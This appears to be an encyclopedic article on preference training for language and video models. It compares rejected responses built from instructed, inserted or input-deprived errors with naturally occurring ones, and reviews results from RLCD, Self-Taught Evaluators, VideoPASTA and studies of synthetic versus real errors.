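# Deliberately Instructed Errors and Naturally Occurring Errors as Rejected Responses in Preference Training

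## Preference pairs and the sources of rejected responses

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt and train the model to favour one answer, the *chosen response*, over the other, the *rejected response* or negative. A rejected response can be a mistake that the model made by itself, or one that a developer obtained by telling a model to answer wrongly, often in a particular way. Both practices are common, and it isn't obvious that the two kinds of mistake are interchangeable.

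### How a pair trains a model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It repeats this for each later token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A twenty-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.12. Longer answers have far smaller probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Sampling* an answer means drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. For a model that handles video, the prompt includes video frames as well as the question.

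The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Older methods first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the policy to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

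In preference training, developers sample two answers to each prompt from a starting model and ask people which is better. They then adjust the policy, the model being trained, so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) measures the change in each response's log-probability against a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. The *margin* is the chosen response's change minus the rejected response's change. If the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's by 0.5, the margin is 1.5, and DPO trains the policy to increase it. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy has so far shifted in favour of the rejected response.

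In that recipe the model writes both responses, so the rejected one is ordinary output that a person liked less. But DPO only needs a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and a developer can get the rejected response from anywhere.

### Five sources of a rejected response

In an invented video, a cook cleans some chillies, coats them in batter and fries them. The example is modelled on a clip that Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) discuss in *VideoPASTA*, their method for training video models. The question is "What does the cook do, and in what order?" The chosen response is "The cook cleans the chillies, coats them in batter and then fries them."

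| Source | What the developer does | A plausible rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own sampled mistake | Asks the ordinary question several times and keeps a wrong answer | "The cook coats the chillies in batter, cleans them and then fries them." |
| Instructed error | Adds an order to claim that everything happens at once | "The cook cleans, coats and fries the chillies all at the same time." |
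| Inserted error | Changes one detail in the correct answer | "The cook cleans the chillies, coats them in batter and then boils them." |
| Deprived-input error | Asks the ordinary question but shows only the last few frames | "The cook drops the chillies into hot oil without preparing them." |
| Another model's mistake | Puts the ordinary question to a smaller model | "The cook washes some green beans and bakes them on a tray." |

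Only the mistake in the top row is a *naturally occurring error* for the model in training, meaning one that it makes when given the ordinary prompt, without being asked to err. *Q-Reflector* (2026), for example, collects such errors on a task where the model sees screenshots from before and after an action in a graphical interface and gives a verdict on the action. The researchers sampled five answers for each pair of screenshots, used those with the wrong verdict as rejected responses, and matched each with an answer to the same input that had the right verdict. They sorted answers by the verdict alone, so an answer with the right verdict could still rest on a bad explanation.

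*Staged errors* are either instructed or inserted, and the two kinds differ in how much of the answer changes. A model instructed to give a wrong answer writes the whole answer from scratch, so its wording, length and tone may change along with the facts. An inserted error is an edit made by a model, a person or a program, and it can change only one detail.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort the existing methods for image models along similar lines in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. Some methods insert hallucinations (claims that don't match the image) into a correct description. In others, the model writes a description, a human or AI expert corrects it, and the uncorrected version becomes the rejected response. In RLAIF-V, the model writes both answers and a stronger model judges which contains fewer hallucinations. The last two approaches both use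 the model's own errors, but the chosen response is an expert's revision in one and the model's own text in the other. Switching methods therefore changes both the chosen and rejected responses, which makes it hard to attribute any difference in results to the rejected ones.

A deprived-input error is harder to classify as instructed or naturally occurring. The model isn't told to err, and it may accurately describe the frames it saw, so its answer is wrong only as a description of the whole video. Lambert describes a similar method for text, used to teach models to follow constraints such as starting every sentence with a given letter. The developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without, then uses the unconstrained answer as the rejected response to the full prompt. Developers can also combine sources of error, as Kulkarni and Fazli do with sparse frames and a flawed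 instruction.

Other models' mistakes are now a large source of rejected responses. *TOUMAII* (2026) is a dataset of 4.5 million pairs for training models to make tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs. Its rejected responses come from small models in three families, chosen because they often make errors in such calls without being told to, such as omitting an argument or using the wrong function name. The paper describes these errors as naturally occurring, which is true for the small models, but a larger policy might never make them. The basic check on each pair confirms only that the small model's answer differs from the reference answer, so some rejected calls may be correct.

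Lambert reports the same approach in Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two language models from 2025. Both teams took chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and rejected responses from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

### On-policy and off-policy

Researchers often call a policy's own responses *on-policy*, but they disagree about which responses count as its own. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data produced by exactly the current version of the model. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training also use it for text from an earlier copy of the same model, such as the copy from just before preference training began. In that usage, *off-policy* text is text from some other model. The experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) stay close to the strict sense, with two answers sampled from the current policy and ranked by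 a separate preference model.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "on-policy" more loosely. It calls a pair on-policy because the policy wrote both answers, even though it wrote the preferred one under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that summarised what the user wanted. By that standard, an instructed error is also on-policy if the policy wrote it.

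In their work on hallucinations, Yang and colleagues instead define a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, given the image and the prompt. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a later method for image models, adopts the same definition. Whether a response is on-policy then depends on how likely the model is to produce it when nobody has asked for a mistake, regardless of who wrote it.

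The two usages can classify the same response differently because developers typically remove the special instruction before training. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) get a rejected response by putting a request for a lower-scoring answer in front of the prompt, then store the answer with the bare prompt. DPO therefore lowers the probability of that answer to a prompt that might never have produced it. Suppose that "all at the same time" has a probability of 0.3 when the model is instructed to say so, and one in a million when it is given only the question about the cook. This answer is on-policy under the looser usage but off-policy under the probability test.

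From here on, *on-policy* means likely to come from the trained model under the ordinary prompt, and *off-policy* means very unlikely to. This is a matter of degree. It makes more sense to compare answers of similar length than to set a fixed threshold, which would be awkward to apply because any long answer has a tiny probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a hundred-token answer has a probability of about three in 100,000.

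*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls DPO itself an off-policy method because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing new during training. "Off-policy" here describes the training procedure, so the pairs can still contain text that the policy would readily produce.

### Why developers stage errors

Someone has to find and label naturally occurring errors, which is expensive when people do the labelling. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks.

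Mining real conversations avoids part of that cost, but the yield is low. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations between users and ChatGPT for signs that the user was pleased or displeased, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of them, about 9%. Some of those complaints concern style or missing detail, so users presumably caught fewer outright mistakes than that. The labels were also noisy. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the human annotators agreed with one another no better.

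Sampling from the model leads to a different shortage, because a usable pair needs a right answer and a wrong answer to the same input. In *Q-Reflector*, 880 inputs gave 559 pairs. The researchers allowed up to two pairs per input, so at least 321 inputs, more than a third, gave none. For some of these the correct label was in dispute, and for others the five samples didn't include both a usable right answer and a usable wrong one. This shortage will probably get worse as models improve, at least on easy inputs, since a model that is right 99 times in 100 usually has to be sampled many times before it errs. Xu and colleagues ask for the worse answer directly, partly because repeated sampling is inefficient. An instruction usually produces a worse answer on the first request, and that answer needs no separate labeling.

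The two answers in a pair can also differ too little. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made this the main argument for *RLCD*, an early method built on contrasting prompts. Methods without human labels usually sampled two answers to one prompt and had a language model score them. The two answers were often about equally good or bad, and in those cases the scores were mostly noise. In one of their examples, both answers advise the user to do something unethical, yet the gap between their scores was wider than in about 60% of pairs.

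Their remedy was to write two versions of the prompt that differ as little as possible, for instance only in the words "harmless" and "harmful", and to label each answer by the prompt that produced it. They acknowledge a price. Pairs near the boundary between good and bad are normally the most instructive for a classifier, and RLCD gives some of them up in exchange for labels that are more often correct. (RLCD uses its pairs to train a reward model, not for DPO, but the reasoning about labels carries over.)

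Small models have particular trouble comparing answers of similar quality. When Xu and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, score its own answers to roughly 60,000 prompts, about 80% of the answers got 4 out of 5. A developer can't build many preference pairs from these scores, because each pair needs one answer that scored higher than the other.

Even a correct label may not help much if the two answers are nearly alike. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that DPO has no learning signal when the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution. Similarly, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO learns little from a prompt if all the model's answers to it earn similar rewards. Developers who deliberately instruct errors can choose how much the two answers differ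 and in what respect. For example, a developer who thinks a video model is weak at ordering events can ask for ordering errors.

These reasons mostly concern cost and control. They don't establish whether instructed errors have the same effect in training as naturally occurring ones, which depends on three questions.

- **Do staged errors resemble real ones?** A model that tends to swap the cleaning and the coating has a different problem from a model that thinks everything happens at once.
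- **What does training on them suppress?** DPO might make the mistake itself less likely. It might also just lower the probability of phrasing that appears only when somebody asks for a mistake.
- **Which kind teaches more?** Here researchers openly disagree. Yang and colleagues, writing on hallucination, expect little from inserted errors, because the errors didn't come from the model in the first place. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the weight on the gap in quality between the two answers. In its main test, pairs written entirely by weak models trained an eight-billion-parameter model as well as an established dataset whose chosen responses came from much stronger ones.

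## How models are prompted to produce rejected responses, and what the developers report

RLCD, a 2023 method from Yang and colleagues, gets bad answers from a model very simply, by using a negative prompt that contrasts with a positive one. The positive prompt must be more likely to bring out the quality the developer wants, and the two prompts should be nearly identical so that the answers don't differ in irrelevant ways. Models responded to very small hints, so the advice to developers is to focus more on keeping the prompts alike than on making the contrast strong.

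For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of short descriptions, such as "thoughtful response" and "thoughtless response", and placed one in parentheses just before the assistant's reply. To sharpen the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies. They also cut many mentions of politeness, because otherwise the trained model soon began most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which was an easy way to raise its reward. The positive and negative prompts for story outlines were less alike. In one negative prompt, the assistant calls the premise difficult and offers an outline on a slightly different topic.

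The main baseline was RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the usual method of having a model score two answers to the same prompt. LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters generated the pairs, but the model being trained was always LLaMA-7B. People then compared 200 pairs of outputs for each task, and GPT-4 compared 1,000. The two human scores in each cell below add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

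| Task | People, RLCD vs RLAIF (7B pairs) | GPT-4 prefers RLCD (7B pairs) | People, RLCD vs RLAIF (30B pairs) | GPT-4 prefers RLCD (30B pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 vs 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 vs 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 vs 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 vs 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 vs 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 vs 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD easily outperformed RLAIF when the smaller model generated the preference pairs. When the larger model generated them, people saw little difference between the two methods, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines by nearly two to one.

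### Cleaner labels or better negatives?

RLCD and RLAIF differ in both how they generate answers and how they label them, so either difference could explain RLCD's wins at 7B. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping RLCD's answers and relabelling them with RLAIF's scoring prompts. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.0% of comparisons on harmlessness, 86.3% on helpfulness and 88.8% on outlines, margins similar to those of RLCD's wins over RLAIF itself. At 30B, relabelling made little difference on harmlessness and helpfulness (54.6% and 47.3%), and the model trained on the relabelled pairs did better on outlines.

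So the 7B result depended heavily on the labels, though the negatives may still have contributed, since wrong labels would spoil any pair. A further experiment gave both methods some trustworthy labels by mixing in 20% human-labelled pairs. RLCD's win rate at 7B fell from 84.8% to 68.9% on harmlessness and from 85.4% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Some narrowing was likely because the two datasets had become more alike, but the drop on helpfulness is large.

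The RLAIF baseline was also very weak at this size. On harmlessness, its reward model agreed with human judgments 35.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 52.4% for RLCD's. Using the positive prompt for both of RLAIF's answers didn't help, and RLCD still won 81.2% of comparisons on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness. The contrast between the prompts therefore mattered, though it both changes the rejected response and makes the label more reliable.

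RLCD's labels were fairly noisy. At 7B, they matched the scores of a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, 54% of the time on harmlessness and 68% on helpfulness, compared with 44% and 56% for RLAIF's labels. By this imperfect measure, the 2023 base model's answer to the "harmful" prompt was worse than its other answer only slightly more often than not.

The paper includes a small mathematical model of why labelling by prompt can still help. In the model, answer quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a value that depends on the prompt, and a model scores the answers with errors of the same spread. Given two answers to one prompt, scoring identifies the better one 75% of the time, but only 52.8% of the time when their quality differs by 0.2 or less. If the centres for the positive and negative prompts are 3 apart, labelling by prompt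 gets 57.4% of these close pairs right, because the answer to the positive prompt is still somewhat more likely to be better. However, a gap that wide would make about 98% of all labels correct. The measured accuracy was at most 74%, so the real prompts probably separated the answers far less.

The most likely explanation is that LLaMA-7B was better at writing a good and a bad answer than at telling them apart. This advantage had mostly disappeared at 30 billion parameters, and today's models are much better at judging answers than either LLaMA model. None of the experiments compares instructed bad answers with ordinary ones whose labels are equally reliable, so RLCD is weak evidence that instructed negatives are better to learn from.

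### A good answer to the wrong question

Later developers have often asked for more specific faults. *SeaPO* (2025) prompts models to inject errors of chosen types into existing answers. *From Proof to Program* (2025) targets the habit of skipping reasoning steps and relying on code output. The researchers told GPT-4.1, the model they were about to train, to rewrite one passage of a good solution to show this fault. They kept only rewrites that left the intermediate and final results unchanged. Both responses therefore reach the right answer and differ in a single passage, which follows RLCD's advice about similarity more strictly than RLCD did.

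In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) produced rejected responses that are well written and may contain no false statements. They gave a model a user's question and a normal answer, and asked it to write a related question with a different meaning, then a high-quality answer to that new question. They used this answer as the rejected response to the original question. In the cooking example, the original question is "What does the cook do, and in what order?" and the altered question might be "What ingredients does the cook use?" A list of chillies, batter and oil answers the altered question but not the original.

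This comes close to producing an error without an instruction to err, because the model's main task is to write a good answer. However, the prompt also includes an instruction that the new answer should not suit the original question.

Wang and colleagues trained a judge, a model that compares two answers and explains which is better, without using DPO. They selected 20,582 prompts that involve reasoning from a set of real conversations and used a version of Mixtral to write both answers to each prompt. They then sampled 15 judgments per pair, kept one that picked the intended winner, and trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgments. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair. They ran five rounds of this judging and training, each time sampling judgments from the newest judge. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how well models pick the better of two answers, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%.

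The developers also tried asking for a bad answer to the original question, with the same set of prompts. A judge trained on those pairs scored 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for one trained with the altered questions. Both scores were above the starting point. The 3.1-point gap is larger than the effect of reordering the answers in the test, which changed a later judge's score by at most 0.6 points, but some of the gap may be due to chance variation in training. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model asked for a bad answer makes it obviously bad, so the judge can identify the worse answer without checking it against the question.

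*Self-Taught Evaluators* also includes naturally occurring errors. Wang and colleagues repeatedly sampled solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used those with a wrong final answer as the rejected responses. The resulting judge scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, slightly above the 81.6% scored by the judge trained with altered questions, but its overall score was lower, at 79.3% against 83.5%. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the errors' origin, because the mathematics judge also trained on entirely different questions.

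Using answers to altered questions as rejected responses in DPO carries a risk that doesn't arise in the same way for a judge. DPO lowers the probability of writing the rejected response, which here is a good answer to another question. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) raises this problem for rejected responses in general. All prompts share the model's parameters, so making a coherent kind of answer less likely under one prompt could also make it less likely where it's useful, even though DPO takes the prompt into account. The paper proposes using the answer twice, as the rejected response to the prompt where it is wrong and as the chosen response to a prompt where it is right. Wang and colleagues' procedure already produces the second prompt.

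### How VideoPASTA makes a pair

In VideoPASTA, Kulkarni and Fazli explicitly prompt a model to make a specific error, then use its output as the rejected response in DPO training. They target three weaknesses of video models: misjudging where things are (spatial), misjudging when things happen (temporal), and failing to connect distant parts of a video (cross-frame).

1. A large video model, InternVL2.5-38B, takes one of 3,000 clips of human activities and writes ten ordinary questions about it. A typical temporal question is "Which major action occurs first, and which follows?"
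2. For each question, the same model writes flawed versions that push towards an error. The temporal template suggests "Claim all actions occur at once, ignoring clear time gaps", or merging several events into one continuous action. The spatial template suggests insisting that every object is fully visible or equally far away. The cross-frame template suggests treating an object that reappears as a different object.
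3. The model that is to be trained answers the ordinary question from densely sampled frames, nominally 32 per second. This is the chosen response.
4. The same model answers a flawed version from one frame per second. This is the rejected response.
5. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-32B, checks the pair. The developers then discard the flawed question and store both responses with the ordinary one.

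The rejected response is therefore both an instructed error and an error caused by depriving the model of input. The paper doesn't report how likely the model is to give such responses to the ordinary question, so it's unclear whether they are on-policy.

With three rejected responses per question, the pipeline could yield 90,000 pairs. For one of the four models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the filter kept about 7.8% of them, or 7,020. It kept more for the other models, and Kulkarni and Fazli cut those sets to the same size. They don't report how many pairs failed for each reason. The filter also checks the chosen response, so it must have removed some pairs because that response was faulty.

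The filter requires a "clear, deliberate misalignment" of the intended type and removes rejected responses that are too similar to the chosen one. Some natural-looking mistakes can pass, since the filter's instructions list a reversed sequence as an acceptable error. A small slip in an otherwise good answer is probably more likely to be removed, although capable models often make this kind of error. Qwen2.5-32B also works from text alone, so it can confirm that two responses contradict each other but can't check either against the video.

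### The reported gains

Kulkarni and Fazli tested each trained model on seven video understanding benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL, with seven billion parameters, improved on all seven, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Its largest gain was on VideoMME, which covers videos from 11 seconds to an hour long, where its score rose from 62.2 to 64.1. InternVL2.5, with eight billion parameters, gained 3.6 to 4.1 points on six benchmarks. Its gain on the seventh, LongVideoBench, is uncertain. The published table lists a gain of 5.2 points and the same score as a rival method, but the abstract gives 3.8 as the largest gain on that benchmark.

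Supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised InternVL2.5's average score by about 0.2 points, compared with roughly 3.9 for VideoPASTA (using the abstract's figure for LongVideoBench). For Qwen2.5-VL, the average gains were 0.4 and 1.0 points. Training against rejected responses clearly helped, at least for InternVL2.5.

The other baselines were two existing preference datasets. LLaVA-Hound-DPO has 17,000 pairs, which its developers made with the help of proprietary models. Training on it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average by 1.0 point and InternVL2.5's by 1.7. TPO (temporal preference optimization) has about 10,000 pairs that contrast answers based on a full video with answers based on a subsample of it. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-VL's average by 0.4. These comparisons favour VideoPASTA in one respect, because only its pairs came from the model being trained. The datasets also differ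 in their questions, size and method of construction, so the kinds of error can't be compared directly.

### Flawed instructions or missing frames?

Kulkarni and Fazli also varied how many frames the model saw when writing each response. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL. Each ratio gives the sampling rate for the chosen response, then the rate for the rejected one. The last column is the plain mean of the changes on all seven benchmarks.

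| Training | TempCompass | VideoMME | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.7 | 62.2 | – |
| Supervised, chosen responses only | 71.8 | 62.5 | +0.4 |
| VideoPASTA, 32:32 | 71.6 | 62.4 | +0.2 |
| VideoPASTA, 32:8 | 72.0 | 63.5 | +0.7 |
| VideoPASTA, 32:1 | 72.3 | 64.1 | +1.0 |
| VideoPASTA, 16:16 | 71.5 | 62.3 | +0.1 |
| VideoPASTA, 16:4 | 71.9 | 63.2 | +0.6 |
| VideoPASTA, 16:1 | 72.1 | 63.7 | +0.8 |

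When the chosen and rejected responses are generated from the same number of frames, the flawed instruction is the only deliberate source of error. The trained model then scores almost the same as the baseline and no better than a model trained without rejected responses. Scores improve when the rejected response is also generated from fewer frames, and the gains grow as the number of frames falls.

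The paper's explanation is that models struggle to detect the subtle errors when there are dense frames on both sides. That's a little hard to reconcile with the instructions, because the filter is supposed to remove subtle errors, and a claim that a cook cleans, coats and fries the chillies all at once isn't subtle. Another possibility is that a model with all the frames gets most of the details right and adds one strange claim, so DPO has little to suppress beyond that claim. With sparse frames, the answer would also miss or confuse real events, which is closer to how a video model goes wrong in use. The paper gives no examples from the equal-frame condition that would help to choose between these explanations.

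An obvious condition, sparse frames with the ordinary question, is missing here. If it did as well as the full method, the flawed instruction would be unnecessary. If it did worse, the instruction and the missing frames would each be contributing. TPO comes closest to this condition, since its rejected responses involve missing frames and no request to err, but it differs in too many other ways to stand in for it.

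These effects are small, and the tables give no error ranges. Changing other settings moved the scores about as much. Kulkarni and Fazli weight spatial, temporal and cross-frame pairs at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and switching to equal weights cut the average gain from 1.0 point to 0.3. Using one rejected response per chosen response instead of three left Qwen2.5-VL below its baseline on five of the seven benchmarks. A single bad result at 32:32 could therefore be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one row, because using sparser frames for the rejected response helped at every step, whether the chosen response had a rate of 32 or 16.

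### Whose responses, and whose questions

In a further experiment, InternVL2.5-38B still wrote the questions, but InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL each trained on the other's responses. Kulkarni and Fazli report that both still improved, and conclude that the method doesn't depend on one model's style. However, both improved less than they did with their own responses. InternVL2.5-8B's average gain fell from about 3.9 points to 2.2, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 1.0 to 0.6.

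Qwen2.5-VL had the higher starting score on five of the seven benchmarks, so its chosen responses were probably more accurate overall. InternVL2.5-8B still learned more from its own responses. This may be because a model benefits most from errors in its own words, or because it learns more easily from correct answers in its own words. The result fits both explanations equally well because the experiment replaced the chosen and rejected responses together.

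Who wrote the questions mattered more than who wrote the responses. When the models in training also wrote their own questions, the average gains shrank to 0.7 for InternVL2.5-8B and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL. The smaller models presumably also wrote the flawed versions, and may have been worse at devising them. Kulkarni and Fazli treat this experiment as proof that a model learns to correct its own failures without a stronger teacher. It does show that a model can improve a little on data it generated entirely by itself, but the failures in that data were still produced on instruction.

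### One kind of error at a time

Kulkarni and Fazli tested whether training on rejected responses with one kind of requested error mainly improves the corresponding skill, such as reasoning about time for errors about time. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on each kind of error separately and scored it on four groups of VideoMME questions. The table shows the changes in score in percentage points.

| Training pairs | Temporal | Spatial | Action | Object |
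|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal errors only (2,300) | +9.0 | +3.5 | −4.8 | −4.6 |
| Spatial errors only (2,300) | +5.1 | +11.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Cross-frame errors only (2,300) | +8.3 | +3.2 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| All three (7,000) | +10.2 | +15.0 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| TPO (10,000) | +12.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO (17,000) | +7.2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.4 |

The spatial results are the best evidence that targeting works. Spatial pairs raised spatial reasoning by 11.2 points, and no other single kind of pair raised it by more than 3.5. Gains in temporal reasoning were much less specific to the type of error. Cross-frame errors helped nearly as much as temporal errors did, and LLaVA-Hound-DPO, which isn't aimed at timing, added 7.2 points. TPO added the most without telling any model to get the order of events wrong, though it used over four times as many pairs as the temporal set. So most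 of the 9.0-point gain from temporal pairs may not depend on the instruction to claim that everything happens at once.

The temporal pairs also lowered scores on action questions by 4.8 points and on object questions by 4.6. The dataset's small size can't be the whole reason, because equally small sets of spatial and cross-frame pairs caused no comparable loss. Perhaps answers that merge several actions into one still contain a lot of correct description, and DPO made some of it less likely along with the false timing. Kulkarni and Fazli don't test this explanation. They argue for using all three kinds of error together, which removed the losses.

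A separate test measured whether training had made Qwen2.5-VL more resistant to false premises. GPT-4o wrote unanswerable questions about 100 videos, such as what happens after a person leaves the room when nobody leaves. The model correctly refused to answer 35.2% of such temporal questions before training, 49.7% after training with VideoPASTA, and 48.2% after training with TPO, so instructed errors were again hardly necessary for the temporal improvement. VideoPASTA led TPO more clearly on spatial questions, by 46.8% to 41.3%. On cross-frame questions, VideoPASTA improved on the baseline's 31.8% by only 1.3 points.

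### Intended errors and natural ones

To check that the instructions worked, Kulkarni and Fazli had GPT-4o examine a random sample of the rejected responses. It judged that 96.1% of the spatial responses, 92.4% of the temporal and 88.3% of the cross-frame contained the intended kind of error. The paper's appendix describes this judge as blind to the intended category, but the printed prompt names the category and asks for a yes or no, which makes agreement easier. Even at face value, the 92.4% measures how often a model gets the timing wrong when told to, not how often it makes that mistake when asked the ordinary question.

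The training curves don't provide that estimate either. During training, the policy came to favour the chosen response in about 70–75% of pairs. This means only that the margin was positive in those pairs, which can happen whether or not the policy was ever likely to write the rejected response.

The paper's examples of Qwen2.5-VL's answers before training include a few natural mistakes. The model confused the order of the steps in the chilli video. When asked what happens between the base layer of green icing and the white icing, it answered that the cook smooths the icing with white icing. Both are errors about time, but neither treats all the events as simultaneous. Some of its cross-frame mistakes look more like the requested ones. For example, it described a camera advertisement as "unrelated clips", which is similar to how the cross-frame template instructs a model to deny connections.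 These few examples were chosen to illustrate improvement, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

None of VideoPASTA's experiments trains on the model's own uninstructed mistakes. Such an experiment would pair the same chosen responses with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL gave to the ordinary question when shown all the frames. Someone would have to find those wrong answers by checking the model's answers against the videos, which the text-only filter can't do.

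## Measurements of how closely staged errors resemble real ones

VideoPASTA's rejected responses usually contained the requested mistake, but that doesn't mean they resemble the model's own mistakes. Resemblance isn't a single property, and a staged error can match real ones in some of these respects but not others:

- *Type.* Swapping two steps of a recipe and merging all the steps into one moment are different mistakes, though both are about time.
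- *Frequency.* If a model swaps steps in 10% of its answers and merges them in 0.1%, a training set with equal numbers of each has the right types in the wrong proportions.
- *Place.* Real errors may cluster in long videos or in the last sentence of an answer, while staged ones can turn up anywhere.
- *Wording.* A model that is following an order to err may use phrases that it would otherwise never write.
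- *Confidence.* The model may find a real mistake quite probable under the ordinary prompt and a staged one almost impossible.

### Ways to measure resemblance

The simplest measurement is to sort staged and real errors into types and compare how often each type occurs. The result depends on how fine the categories are. If "wrong about time" is one category, a model that swaps two steps looks the same as one that merges all the steps.

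Exact-match coverage is a stricter measure. Researchers generate many staged errors for the same point in an answer and check whether the real error is among them, which is practical only when errors are short. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) drew 10,000 staged steps for each real wrong step and found nearly all of the real ones at least once. High coverage doesn't mean that each error is as common among staged errors as among real ones, because an error that turns up once in 2,000 tries has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000.

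Researchers can also train a classifier to tell staged errors from real ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no usable difference. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because a trivial cue such as length may produce it. More commonly, researchers train a detector to separate staged errors from correct text, then test it on real errors. If it does badly, the two kinds of error probably differ, but they may differ even if it does well, since a detector that has learned to check claims against a source should catch both.

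A different measurement, for confidence, compares the log-probability a model gives the same answer with and without the instruction to make the error. Suppose a model gives "The cook cleans, coats and fries the chillies all at the same time" a probability of 0.9 when instructed to claim that everything happens at once, and 0.001, or about once in 1,000 tries, when given only the question. The natural logarithms are about −0.1 and −6.9, a gap of 6.8, which means the instruction has made the sentence 900 times as likely.

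Since long answers always have low probabilities, it is best to compare a staged error with a mistake of similar length that the model makes unprompted. If the version with two steps swapped has a probability of 0.05, its natural logarithm is −3.0, and the staged sentence's is 3.9 lower. The probabilities of individual tokens can also help show where the gap comes from. If most of it falls on the word "all", the false claim is the unlikely part, but if it is spread over the whole sentence, the wording is unusual too.

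This measurement takes little compute because the model only has to score existing text twice. None of the comparisons below includes it, so their evidence about confidence is indirect.

### Summaries and software bugs

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared staged and real errors in news summaries. They used the datasets XSum, whose one-sentence summaries combine information from across an article, and CNN/Daily Mail, whose longer summaries stay close to the article's wording. They staged some errors by changing a correct summary by rule, for instance by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or adding "not". For others, they took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which they assumed would often contain false details.

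They then sorted errors by hand, including those in 100 XSum summaries by a model called BART and 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries by ten models. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors added information that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors garbled information from the article, often when a model compressed or merged sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rule-based edits rarely produced this kind of error about events, except by swapping pronouns.

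Detectors trained on the staged errors were over 90% accurate on new staged errors. On real errors, they scored 64–77% for CNN/Daily Mail and 51–54% for XSum, where guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached 78.7% on XSum, but detectors trained on those real errors scored at most 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 77% for the best detector trained on staged errors. So real errors were better training data only when they came from the same task as the test summaries.

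*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) compares artificial and real bugs of the same type. The researchers randomly inserted bugs into working code by making it use the wrong variable, then trained a detector to find them. The detector was nearly perfect on new artificial bugs. On real bugs of this type from GitHub, recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56% and precision (the share of warnings that are correct) by 7%. Since the type was the same, the loss must come from finer differences, such as where the bugs occur or which variables they confuse. Precision then fell to 3% when the researchers added a large amount of bug-free code, but that was because real bugs are rare, not because they look different.

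A second experiment isolated the origin of the bugs more directly. He and colleagues trained detectors on artificial bugs, then trained them further on a realistic mix of mostly bug-free code and a few hundred real bugs. In a control, they replaced the real bugs in that mix with artificial ones. On real test bugs, the results were:

| Bug type | Second-stage bugs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
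| Wrong variable | Real | 64.8% | 13.7% |
| Wrong variable | Artificial | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Wrong operator | Real | 52.3% | 44.0% |
| Wrong operator | Artificial | 26.9% | 5.9% |

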